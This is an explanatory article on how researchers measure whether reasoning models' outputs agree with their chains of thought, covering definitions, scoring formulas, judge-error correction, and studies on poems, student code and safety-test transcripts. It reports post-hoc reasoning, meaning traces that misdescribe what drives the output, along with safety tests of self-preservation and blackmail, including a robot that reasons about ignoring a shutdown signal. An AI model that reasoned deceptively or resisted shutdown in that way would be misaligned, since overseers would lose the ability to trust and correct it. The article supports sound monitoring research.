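# Does a reasoning model's output match its stated reasoning? Consistency rates and chain-of-thought faithfulness in generative tasks

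## What does it mean for stated reasoning to match an output?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate reasoning before its final response. This intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The final response is the output, which can be an answer to a question, a poem, a program, a picture or a command to a car. The practice began in 2022, when researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt contained worked-out reasoning or just asked them to think step by step. Models trained to do this unprompted began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts.

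A reasoning trace reads like an account of how the model produced its output, and it often includes a plan, so one can compare the output with that plan. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) applied such a check to transcripts of AI safety tests and found mismatches in 1% or less of them for some pairings of model and test, and in 26% for another.

### How a trace and an output come about

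A language model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A reasoning model starts from the user's prompt and writes the trace before the output, so the trace can influence the output. *Thinking Mode*, a guide for programmers from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes this order, with the chain of thought first and the final answer second, in separate fields.

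A model's output doesn't have to follow its stated reasoning. No separate software carries out the plan, and in the basic procedure none checks the output against the plan before the user gets the result. The output can also depend directly on the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents this as two routes from the prompt P to the answer A, one through the chain of thought C (P → C → A) and a shortcut that bypasses it (P → A). For example, a model could plan an unrhymed poem and then produce rhymes anyway because the word "poem" in the prompt makes rhymes likely.

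Training may not make a model's stated reasoning match its output. One typical method, outcome-based reinforcement learning, rewards the final output and ignores the reasoning, so a model isn't penalized for a trace that misdescribes a high-scoring output. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University who also works for the AI company Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to produce faithful chains of thought. William Merrill of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago sees "no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful". These are expert opinions about incentives and don't establish how often reasoning and output differ in practice.

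A model may also, in effect, settle on its output before it finishes the trace, or before it starts. Any reasoning that follows is post-hoc reasoning, which justifies a choice already made. Readers will have trouble spotting it because, as *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) points out, these later steps can look like normal reasoning.

### Full traces, summaries and later explanations

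Much of what people read as a model's reasoning is a summary of the trace. DeepSeek returns the trace itself, but the big American developers withhold theirs. OpenAI states in its documentation that it does not expose raw reasoning tokens and that programmers get a summary only if they ask for one. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide for its Claude models, the visible text is always a summary written by a different model, and newer models omit even the summary by default. Google's *Gemini thinking* likewise describes "thought summaries" that replace the raw thoughts. These can contain images as well as text, and Google warns that they may be empty.

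Comparing an output with a summary of the reasoning can mislead, because the summary may omit or change what the model wrote. If a summary mentions a twelve-line poem and the poem has fourteen lines, the model may have changed its plan in a passage that the summary left out. Agreement between the summary and the output is no more reliable, since the summary may have removed a contradiction in the reasoning. Santano had only summaries for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models in the study, and cautions that its results depend on the summaries having kept every relevant detail.

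An explanation that a user requests afterwards cannot have shaped the poem, because the poem is already part of the text on which the explanation depends. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, add that a model may produce its answer and its explanation by different internal processes. They call such explanations "post-hoc", which describes when the model wrote them. Post-hoc reasoning inside a trace is harder to detect because it appears before the output, although the model had already made the choice it defends.

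### Consistency, faithfulness, validity and plausibility

Consistency means that the content of the trace agrees with the output, judged from the two alone. The most concrete way to check it is through declared intentions, which are checkable statements in the trace about what the output will contain or do, such as "twelve lines" or "no rhyme". Santano uses a looser standard and asks whether a reader can follow a line of thought from the reasoning to the output. Under this standard, the answer doesn't have to be correct, and only the plan the model settles on counts, so it may consider a sonnet and then choose something else.

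How much support the trace must give the answer is less obvious. *CORA* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, requires that the thinking "semantically supports or leads to the answer". A trace fails if it contradicts the answer or gives no substantive grounds for it. Santano's scheme similarly marks down reasoning too thin to have produced the answer. A less demanding check, which looks only for broken intentions, would pass a trace consisting of "I'll write a nice poem" because it contradicts nothing. Any consistency rate, meaning the share of outputs or declared intentions that pass, depends on which standard the researchers chose.

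Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". This definition predates reasoning models, but researchers still use it as a starting point. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) is one example. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation approximates the process and loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input where the two differ. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs.

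*Faithfulness as Information Flow* breaks the idea into three requirements:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace contains the information relevant to the answer.
- **Completeness:** once the trace is known, the prompt adds little information about the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is the conditional mutual information, the amount that P still adds to a prediction of A when C is already given.
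- **Necessity:** the trace plays a causal part in producing the answer.

A trace can meet one of these and fail another. For example, a plan might list everything that appears in the poem without having influenced it.

Validity is the soundness of the reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace valid when its steps are correct by the rules of their domain and fit both one another and the conclusion. The fit with the conclusion overlaps with consistency, so it is cleaner to treat it as consistency and use validity only for the reasoning itself. Validity also doesn't determine faithfulness. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) warns that a model may still have done useful reasoning internally when its trace is invalid. Validity applies less to creative work, where a choice may rest on a preference, such as a fondness for lighthouses, that is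 neither sound nor unsound.

Plausibility is how convincing the reasoning is to a human reader. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) defines it as coherence with human reasoning and understanding, and attributes part of models' persuasiveness to training on human feedback, which helps them write coherent narratives. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human readers can judge only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to confirm that an explanation is faithful would not need the explanation. They worry that a judge could read a convincing explanation of why a system predicts that a defendant will reoffend and mistake it for the system's actual reasoning.

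An invented example shows how the four differ. A user asks for a twelve-line poem about a west-facing harbour, and the model writes a plan, then the poem.

| What happens | Consistent | Faithful | Valid | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan is to end on the lighthouse lamp going out, "because that closes the night". The poem ends that way, but the real cause is a sample poem in the prompt with the same ending. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
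| The plan is for twelve lines. The model works from the plan, loses count and writes thirteen. | No | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| The trace contains the sentence "The harbour faces west, so the sun rises over the water." Because of it, the poem opens with a sunrise over the water. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, to a hasty reader |
| The whole trace is "4 4 4. gulls. lamp out." Every fragment steers the poem, which has three four-line stanzas, some gulls and a dark lamp. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

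The "Faithful" column can be filled in only because the example is invented. The first trace and its poem would look the same if the stated reason had been the real one. Readers can count the poem's lines and look for a lamp, but they need an experiment to learn whether the plan affected the poem. Nwadike and colleagues suggest changing a step that should matter and seeing whether the output changes accordingly.

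Parcalabescu and Frank doubt even that. They argue that tests that edit a model's input and compare its responses still measure only whether the responses are consistent with each other, which they call self-consistency, and not the internal process. They regard self-consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. If the same principle applies to traces and outputs, the thirteen-line poem makes "necessary" somewhat doubtful. Read strictly, the trace was unfaithful because it was wrong about one feature of the poem, but on Jacovi and Goldberg's graded view it was a good guide to a process that made one mistake. The graded view seems more useful for long outputs, where at least one mistake is almost certain.

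### Why a poem is harder to check than a multiple-choice answer

In a multiple-choice test, the output is a single letter. The trace usually arrives at one of the options, which the checker compares with that letter. The format also suits experiments on faithfulness. In most of that research, according to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers plant one known cue in the prompt and measure one behaviour they defined beforehand.

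A request for a poem about a harbour has countless acceptable results, so there is no answer key. If the trace lists five planned features and the poem has only four, someone must decide whether the whole poem fails or only the missing feature does. Another trace may contain only a vague plan, such as "something evocative", which almost any poem would match. The poem will also include many details that are not in the trace, such as a dog on the quay, and these do not contradict it.

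Some omissions from the trace do matter, though. *Would this change your answer?* describes a request for an alternate-history timeline in which the user calls Woodrow Wilson "the world's first fascist dictator". The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson, and nobody could have predicted this from the trace. The paper does not class the case as unfaithful in the traditional sense, because the trace gives no false cause. A check of declared intentions could also miss it if the trace never said which Wilson would appear.

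The output may also be in a different medium from the reasoning. If a plan calls for a red boat to the left of the pier, a person or a program has to decide whether an orange-brown hull in the picture counts as red. A mistake in that decision can be mistaken for a mismatch between plan and picture. With a driving model, the trace might contain "slow down for the pedestrian" while the output is numbers for speed and steering, so the researchers have to choose how large a drop in speed counts as slowing down.

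### Why people want the measurement

One reason to compare a model's reasoning with its output is debugging. Google advises developers who get an unexpected response to study the thought summaries, see how the model broke down the task, and correct it from there. Nwadike and colleagues argue more generally that final-answer accuracy gives little help in diagnosing what went wrong. Comparing the trace with the output can at least narrow down the cause. Suppose a user asks for a twelve-line poem and gets thirteen lines. If the plan was for twelve, the error probably occurred during writing, whereas a plan for thirteen suggests that the model misread the request. This inference assumes that the model was using its plan.

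Safety evaluations test models for deception or dangerous capabilities, among other things, and evaluators increasingly treat the trace as evidence, for instance that a model recognised a constraint or weighed the consequences. Santano argues that if the reasoning does not connect to the answer, the evaluation does not measure what it is meant to measure. Auditors of these evaluations often have only finished transcripts and cannot go back and alter the prompts. They can still check consistency, which gives it a great practical advantage over faithfulness.

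Another question is how far to rely on a trace at all. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool for people who read traces to decide how much to trust an output. They were concerned that errors scattered through long traces lead to misplaced trust. Safety researchers would also like to monitor traces for signs of misbehaviour. Santano treats consistency as necessary but not sufficient for such monitoring, because a transcript can pass the consistency check even when its reasoning is entirely post-hoc.

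## How is a consistency rate calculated?

A consistency rate is a simple fraction, but before calculating it, researchers must decide which statements in a trace count as intentions, who or what checks them against the output, and how to combine the results.

### Turning a trace into a list of checks

Suppose a user asks a model for a poem about a harbour, and the model writes this reasoning trace: "A sonnet? No, twelve lines in three stanzas, unrhymed. Gulls somewhere. End on the lamp going out." The trace contains five declared intentions: the twelve lines, the three stanzas, the lack of rhyme, the gulls and the final image. The sonnet doesn't count because the model considered and rejected it.

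Real traces are often harder to read. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether outputs followed their traces, with unusually explicit rules for separating options from decisions. As in Santano's scheme, only the last settled conclusion or plan counts. Earlier alternatives, conditional branches ("if there's room, add a boat") and quoted instructions don't count unless the model adopts them in the trace.

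The judge also may not use the output to fill a gap in the plan. If the trace leaves open whether the poem will end on the lamp or the gulls, the judge may not infer from a poem that ends on the lamp that this was the plan. A judge who has seen the poem can easily read its ending into an ambiguous trace.

The judge gives a verdict of "agree", "disagree" or "undetermined", and a short quotation from each text as evidence. "Undetermined" covers traces with no plan specific enough to compare. Anwar and colleagues report the share of "agree" verdicts among all cases, so a vague trace lowers the rate as much as a disagreement does. If 100 outputs receive 70 "agree", 10 "disagree" and 20 "undetermined" verdicts, the consistency rate is 70% by their method, but 87.5% if the undetermined cases are excluded.

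The next step is to check each intention against the output. A program can count lines and stanzas or search for the word "gull". Rhyme is harder to check because it depends on pronunciation, and someone has to read the last line to decide whether the lamp goes out. A person can do this for a few dozen poems, but researchers usually use a model judge for thousands.

Researchers also have to decide how strict the check should be. In *ReFIne* (2025), a model first states its understanding of a problem, the relevant facts and a plan. A model judge then gives the later reasoning a separate pass or fail for following each of the three. The reasoning passes on the plan only if it follows every step in order and adds none. Under this rule, a poem would fail if it included a dog on the quay that wasn't in the plan. Anwar and colleagues ignore added details unless they change a commitment, so the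 dog wouldn't affect their result.

### Whole outputs or single items

Suppose the poem has twelve unrhymed lines in three stanzas and ends on the lamp, but contains no gulls. It has kept four of its five declared features. There are two common ways to score this:

- Whole-output rate = outputs in which every item passes ÷ all outputs
- Per-item rate = items that pass ÷ all items

Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if output i passes item j and 0 if it fails, mᵢ the number of items for output i, and N the number of outputs. The whole-output rate is (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ cᵢⱼ, where the product is 1 only if every item passes. The per-item rate is (Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σᵢ mᵢ). The poem without gulls scores 0 on the whole-output rate and 0.8 on the per-item rate.

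The gap between the per-item rate and the whole-output rate grows with the length of the plan. If a model keeps each planned feature 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will keep all five features of a short plan 77% of the time, but all twenty features of a long plan only 36% of the time. The whole-output rate therefore favours models with short or vague plans. Trivial intentions such as "write in English" inflate the per-item rate.

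The per-item rate can itself be calculated in two ways. The formula above pools all the items, so a poem with twenty declared features has twenty times the weight of a poem with one. The alternative is to calculate a rate for each poem and average those rates. If one poem contains four of its five declared features and another contains its only one, pooling gives 5/6, or 0.83, and averaging 0.8 and 1 gives 0.9.

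The judge's mistakes also affect the whole-output rate more, because one wrong verdict can change the result for the entire output. If a judge is correct on 98% of items and its errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake in about a third of outputs with twenty items.

### Why the rate needs a baseline

A plan can match a poem it had little influence on. Most harbour poems mention water and many mention gulls, so a plan that includes both will match plenty of poems the model wrote from other plans.

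One can estimate this overlap by sampling several traces and outputs from the same prompt, then pairing each trace with another trace's output. If, for example, the per-item rate is 0.80 for the true pairs and 0.60 for the shuffled pairs, only the difference of 0.20 is specific to the trace. The prompt and the model's general habits can account for the other 0.60. The difference can also be expressed as half of the largest possible improvement, which is 0.40 (1.00 − 0.60).

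The baseline can hide real consistency, though. If a model plans twelve lines and writes twelve lines every time, the shuffled pairs will also match perfectly and the difference will be zero, even if the plan determined the length of every poem. A small difference is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores its plans, especially if its plans are all alike.

Anwar and colleagues use a related comparison, which needs no judge but does need access to the model's probabilities. They sample n traces and outputs for a prompt x. For each output oᵢ, they compare its probability given its own trace zᵢ with its average probability given all the traces from that prompt:

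rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here π is the probability the model assigns, and |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. A score of zero means the output was no more likely after its own trace than after the average one. A high score means the trace helps to predict the output, but not necessarily that the two agree. Anwar and colleagues point out that a trace whose apparent meaning always conflicts with the output can be just as informative. If a model always rhymed after planning not to rhyme, and never rhymed after planning to, its traces would predict its poems very well.

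Shuffling also has to pair each plan with outputs from the same prompt. If the outputs came from different prompts, the baseline would be too low, because a plan for a harbour poem will match another harbour poem better than it matches a poem about a desert.

### A scanner for safety tests

Santano calculated whole-output rates for transcripts of AI safety tests, using a scanner built around a model judge, Claude Opus 4.6. The judge receives the system prompt, question, trace and answer. If the answer is missing, it labels the transcript "not applicable". Otherwise it checks for six kinds of inconsistency in the order below and assigns the first that fits. If none fits, it labels the transcript consistent.

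| Order | Kind of inconsistency | Meaning | Benchmark cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Absent reasoning | The text restates the question or makes general remarks without reasoning about it | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Contradictory reasoning | The trace argues in incompatible directions | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Apparent confusion | The trace is incoherent and builds toward no conclusion | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
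| 4 | Reasoning reversal | The trace concludes one thing and the answer commits to another | 7 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores specific considerations in the trace | 7 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 6 | Perfunctory reasoning | The trace is too thin to have plausibly produced the answer | 5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Santano fixed the order so that the judge would not default to familiar labels, such as reversal, when a rarer one fits better. However, the judge first checks for absent reasoning, contradictory reasoning and apparent confusion. These are defects of the trace alone, so a transcript can fail before the judge compares the trace with the answer.

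The last three columns of the table come from a benchmark of 60 transcripts with known labels: 15 consistent, 32 inconsistent, 8 to which the scheme doesn't apply and 5 borderline. All derive from running DeepSeek V4 Pro on InstrumentalEval, a test for behaviour such as self-preservation and power-seeking. Santano left the consistent transcripts alone and edited either the reasoning or the answer in the others. In one, a warehouse robot decides in its reasoning to ignore a shutdown signal but accepts the shutdown in the edited answer.

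Precision is the share of the labels assigned by the judge that were correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it found. Santano reports an overall precision of 0.96 and recall of 0.71. The judge correctly labelled none of the cases of contradictory reasoning, but it is unclear whether it labelled them consistent or gave them the wrong type of inconsistency. The "consistent" label had a precision of 0.94, so few inconsistent transcripts can have received it, but the overall recall of 0.71 seems to imply that many did.

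The groups are also very small, and some recall figures don't match the listed counts (0.75 of 7 is 5.25, which isn't a whole number). Santano probably also counted some borderline cases under these headings.

The choice of judge made a large difference. With the same instructions and benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a recall of 0.63 with a precision of 0.73, while DeepSeek V4 Flash reached a recall of 0.39. Using DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge would probably have produced a higher consistency rate because it missed more inconsistencies.

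### What the scanner found

Santano then ran the scanner on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A fourth model, GPT-5.4, was excluded because it returned no reasoning under the default settings. Inconsistency rates ranged from 0% to 26%, depending on the model and the test.

On MORU, a set of open-ended questions about moral uncertainty, the rates were 0.9% for DeepSeek, 1.0% for Gemini and 10.0% for gpt-oss-120b. Most of the higher rates came from SAD, a multiple-choice test of what a model knows about itself and its situation. Santano used three subsets of 100 questions each. In one, the model has to identify which stage of its development a piece of text came from. The rates there were 26% for Gemini, 15% for DeepSeek and 7% for gpt-oss-120b. On a subset about influence, the rates were 17% for DeepSeek and 6% for Gemini.

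Multiple choice has the simplest output but the most mismatches. Santano attributes this to some models treating reasoning as a formality when they only have to return a letter. The kinds of inconsistency fit this explanation, since most cases involve perfunctory or absent reasoning rather than outright reversals. However, it doesn't cover gpt-oss-120b, which did better on every SAD subset than on MORU. The subject matter also changed with the format, so these results can't isolate the effect of multiple choice.

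The 26% may have a more mundane explanation. Gemini returned only summaries of its reasoning, and most of its flagged transcripts on that subset were categorized as perfunctory reasoning. Summaries are short by design, so the judge may have penalized some transcripts as thin even though the full trace adequately supported the answer.

Some individual verdicts look doubtful too. The scanner counted one DeepSeek transcript as inconsistent because its trace was empty. It is reasonable to report an empty trace to an auditor, but it contains no reasoning for the answer to contradict. In another case, gpt-oss-120b was asked to advise on faster drilling that might kill organisms. In its trace, the model noted that it could offer a neutral statement about ethics, then settled on "a brief refusal", which it gave. The scanner flagged this as abandonment because the neutral statement was missing. Anwar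 and colleagues' rules for safety questions would count it as agreement, since a refusal that follows an explicit decision to refuse passes even if a promised explanation is missing.

The 0% is much less informative than the 26% because it rests on one transcript per model. The transcripts come from Agentic Misalignment, a simulated company in which a model might resort to blackmail or leak information. Even a model that was inconsistent 95% of the time would produce a consistent transcript one time in twenty. Santano also treats the result as illustrative.

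A rate from 100 transcripts is also uncertain. For Gemini's 26 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 35%. For DeepSeek's 15 out of 100 on the same questions, it is about 9% to 23%. The intervals overlap, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The gap between Gemini's 26% and its 1% on MORU is far too large to be sampling noise. However, these intervals account only for sampling error and assume that every verdict was correct.

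### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge can miss real inconsistencies and can also flag outputs that are fine. If researchers know how often each happens, they can correct the rate. Two quantities matter:

- Sensitivity is the share of inconsistent outputs that the judge flags, which is the same as recall.
- Specificity is the share of consistent outputs that it passes.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are truly inconsistent, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 140 of the 200 inconsistent outputs and 40 of the 800 consistent ones. The observed rate is 180 in 1,000, or 18%, although the true rate is 20%.

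The correction runs this calculation backwards. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.18 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.13 ÷ 0.65 = 0.20.

The correction can be small even for a judge with noticeable flaws, because missed cases and false alarms partly cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, reported an observed rate of 26.1% and a corrected rate of 26.5%. In a check of 200 add-ons, its classifier had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%.

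Low rates are easier to misread. If the invented judge had flagged only 4% of outputs, the formula would give an impossible −1.5%. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 flags 5% of consistent outputs, so an observed 4% is no evidence of real inconsistency. A low rate can also mislead when the judge rarely raises false alarms but misses most problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined judges with a recall of about 0.2 on customer-transaction agents, and concluded that a near-zero rate from such a judge is almost no evidence about the true rate. If the judge flags 10% of cases, the true rate could be roughly 29% to 56%, depending on the assumed specificity.

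That range is only illustrative, partly because the recall figure counted patterns of error, while the rate would count single conversation turns. It's easy to make the same mistake with reasoning traces by using a sensitivity measured on single intentions to correct a rate for whole outputs.

A weak judge also makes the correction unstable. With a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.70, the denominator is 0.10, so a change of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by ten. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability and against assuming that a judge makes the same errors on every model. Sensitivity and specificity are also estimated from a limited set of human labels, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from both those labels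 and the test sample.

There is too little evidence to correct Santano's 26% reliably in this way. The true rate would be about 37% if there were no false alarms and the recall of 0.71 held. But that recall was measured on edited DeepSeek transcripts, and there is little reason to expect the same figure for summaries of Gemini's reasoning. The evidence on false alarms is also limited. The judge passed all 15 consistent transcripts in the benchmark, but a judge that wrongly flagged 18% of consistent transcripts would still pass all 15 about one time in twenty. A hand-labelled sample of Gemini's own transcripts would be much more informative than the formula.

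### Predicting the output from the trace

A judge who sees a trace and an output together may find a connection between them too easily. The forward test avoids this by giving a second model only the trace and having it predict the output. The researchers then compare this prediction with the original output.

Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, used this test on simulated pupils who get maths problems wrong. Each trace contains a mistake that should lead to a particular wrong answer. The researchers hide the answer and ask a model to continue the reasoning without correcting it. The forward consistency rate is the share of cases in which the model arrives at the pupil's wrong answer:

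(1/N) Σᵢ [âᵢ = aᵢ⁻]

Here âᵢ is the reconstructed answer, aᵢ⁻ is the pupil's wrong answer, and the bracket is 1 when they are equal and 0 otherwise.

The result depends heavily on which model reads the trace. Without worked examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the wrong answer 21.6% of the time and gave the correct one 70.4% of the time, despite the instruction to preserve mistakes. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b reproduced about 50%. Ikram and colleagues got their best result, 70.2%, with a small Llama model they had trained for the task. Strong models do poorly at this task because they can solve the problem without the trace.

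Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote new traces for known wrong answers, 26,584 in all. A model judge gave 67.3% of these the top mark for realism, but the trained Llama model recovered the intended answer from only 42.9%. So a trace can look like a believable account of a mistake even when a model can't recover the wrong answer from it. Some of the gap must come from the Llama model's own errors, though, since it also failed on almost 30% of the original test traces.

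*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces a variant called Sufficiency of Reasoning. Yu and colleagues delete any exact statement of the answer from the trace so that the second model can't copy it. That model then answers twice, once with the question and the trace and once with the trace alone. The score is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A match suggests that the question adds no information beyond the trace, which is close to the completeness requirement in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a trace can score well without containing every necessary step.

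Neither version works directly for a poem, because no reader could reconstruct twelve particular lines from a short plan. An evaluator could instead show the reader a plan and four poems from the same prompt, and ask which poem belongs to the plan. The baseline would be 25%, the success rate from guessing.

### A different quantity with the same name

*Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an "inconsistency rate" of 25.65% for a model that predicts movement paths and 24.83% for one that locates objects in pictures. The first figure measures something different from Santano's 26%, although the two numbers are almost identical.

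GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A response's advantage is its score minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Wang and colleagues sample four traces per prompt and four answers from each trace. A trace's advantage depends on the average reward of its four answers, and each answer also has its own advantage. Their inconsistency rate is the share of answers whose advantage has the opposite sign from their trace's, which means training would encourage one and discourage the other.

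Suppose a trace places a bottle to the left of a robot arm. Three of its four answers give accurate coordinates and earn a reward of 1, while the fourth is slightly off and earns 0. If the average reward over all traces is 0.5, the trace has a positive advantage and the fourth answer has a negative one. This counts as an inconsistency, even though the fourth answer also puts the bottle to the left of the arm, because the calculation uses only rewards and doesn't compare the content of the trace with that of the answer.

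## How often do written text and code follow the reasoning before them?

### A poem about a curious cat

In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) asked a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for a poem about a curious cat. The poem had to have a title in double angle brackets, fewer than thirteen sentences and no commas. The model identified these constraints in its trace but broke all three. After Ren and colleagues trained it further on following instructions, its next attempt met all three.

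It is not entirely clear what went wrong the first time. Ren and colleagues write in their main discussion that the answer diverged from the thinking, and their appendix adds that the model mostly produced a detailed thought process instead of a poem. If so, the model kept planning in the space meant for the poem and hardly began to carry out the plan. A consistency check would fail the output either way, but not writing the poem is a different fault from using commas after deciding not to.

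The second attempt met the user's three constraints but missed two parts of the plan in the model's trace. The plan was for "around 10-12 lines", with full stops, exclamation marks or question marks in place of commas, and imagery such as yarn and sun. The poem has yarn and a sunlit yard, but it is longer than twelve lines and goes many lines in a row without a full stop. A lenient judge might accept the line count because of the word "around".

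To measure how often reasoning and response agree, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge whether the two matched on two sets of prompts. IFEval has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. CFBench has 1,000 prompts drawn from more than 200 real-life situations. Ren and colleagues report that consistency rose significantly on both after training. They give scores only for whole benchmarks, not separately for poems or stories.

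The share of constraints that the outputs met gives a rough idea of what to expect. If a trace restates every constraint correctly and adds no plans of its own, the output follows the trace exactly when it follows the prompt. The figures below, for the model that wrote the cat poem, would then also be its consistency rates:

| | IFEval, before | IFEval, after | CFBench, before | CFBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
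| Constraints met | 70.7% | 80.5% | 73.1% | 78.8% |
| Prompts with every constraint met | 61.7% | 71.7% | 36.0% | 42.0% |

The two rows show the per-item and whole-output rates. On CFBench, the whole-output rate is about half the per-item rate, so the choice of rate affects the result at least as much as the training did.

This also suggests a simple explanation for the rise in consistency. The training rewarded responses for meeting the constraints in the prompt, and the reward didn't compare them with the trace. An output that meets more constraints will agree more often with a trace that repeats them, even if the model relies on the trace no more than before. Ren and colleagues instead interpret the improved consistency as a reason why their method works on so many tasks. Plans that appear only in the trace, such as the yarn and the line count, would be a better test of that interpretation.

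### Code written in the role of a student

In *INSIDE the Student's Mind*, Niousha, Kang and Norouzi (2026) tested plans of this second kind, in which the model decides what to do. They simulated students in an introductory Python course at the University of California, Berkeley. The model gets a programming exercise, up to ten of a real student's earlier attempts and an AI tutor's feedback on them. It then writes what the student might be thinking, followed by the student's next attempt. The task is partly role-play, because a model that could solve the exercise has to write as a novice still struggling with it.

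A model judge, GPT-5-mini, splits this inner dialogue into separate claims about what the student will do, such as "I will add a base case". It checks each claim against the difference between the previous code and the new code. The score for one attempt is

self-consistency = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ

where n is the number of claims, and sᵢ is 1 if the change to the code reflects claim i and 0 if it doesn't. Niousha and colleagues average these scores over all attempts. They also calculate a second score, called alignment, which uses the same claims but checks them against the change that the real student made.

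Self-consistency and alignment can differ widely. In one exercise, students had to count the eights in a number, and one student had submitted an empty function. The simulated dialogue contained a sensible plan: check the last digit, add one if it is an eight, repeat for the remaining digits and stop at zero. If the judge counts four claims and the model's code carries out all of them, self-consistency is 1. But the real student ignored the feedback and submitted the empty function again, so alignment is 0.

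Niousha and colleagues compared two groups of models. The prompted models had only instructions to go on. The fine-tuned models had also trained on real students' submissions, paired with inner dialogues that GPT-5 wrote after seeing what each student did next. These are some of the results for exercises that also appeared in the training data, though with different students:

| Model | Claims reflected in the model's own code | Claims reflected in the real student's code |
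|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 97.6% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 90.9% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 91.9% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 86.9% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 83.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 85.0% | 51.8% |

With new exercises included, self-consistency ranged from 86.9% to 99.0% for the prompted models and from 83.0% to 87.3% for the fine-tuned ones. Alignment ranged from 44.4% to 57.9% across both groups.

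GPT-5 had the most consistent dialogues and code but was among the worst at imitating students. On the exercises that Niousha and colleagues examined most closely, prompted models passed around 80% of the tests from the first attempt, while real students started with low pass rates and improved sharply near the end. GPT-5 seems to have both planned and written code as a competent programmer would, so its consistency was not evidence that it had captured how a student thinks.

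Alignment can't fully answer that either, since nobody recorded what the students were thinking. The score compares the dialogue only with the students' edits, and sometimes there were no edits to match. Niousha and colleagues found that in 48% of 25 dialogues from the lowest-scoring quarter, the student had resubmitted the same code. In another 44%, the dialogue showed the student taking in more of the feedback than they really had.

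The student comparison also gives a rough baseline. Almost half of GPT-5's claims matched a change that a student made to the same program, probably because the feedback pointed to an obvious next step. GPT-5's own code matched its claims 52 percentage points more often. A shuffled baseline using code from another GPT-5 attempt would probably be higher, because two GPT-5 attempts should resemble each other more than either resembles a beginner's.

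There are other reasons to treat the high scores with some caution. The formula counts only the claims in the dialogue, so a model loses no points for code changes that the dialogue doesn't mention. GPT-5 can also reason in a hidden trace before it replies. It may have worked out the code there and written the student's thoughts afterwards, in which case the 97.6% measures agreement between two parts of one output.

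The judge was reasonably accurate. Its verdicts matched human verdicts for 88% of claims in 25 dialogues. It also scored 95.2% on 209 dialogues that GPT-5 had written to fit a known edit, where nearly every claim should match. However, a judge that approves almost everything would also do well on that second test. The gap between about 98% and 46% for GPT-5 is much too large for the judge's errors to explain, but I wouldn't put much weight on the gap between 87% and 85% for the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B.

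### Translations with mistakes in the reasoning

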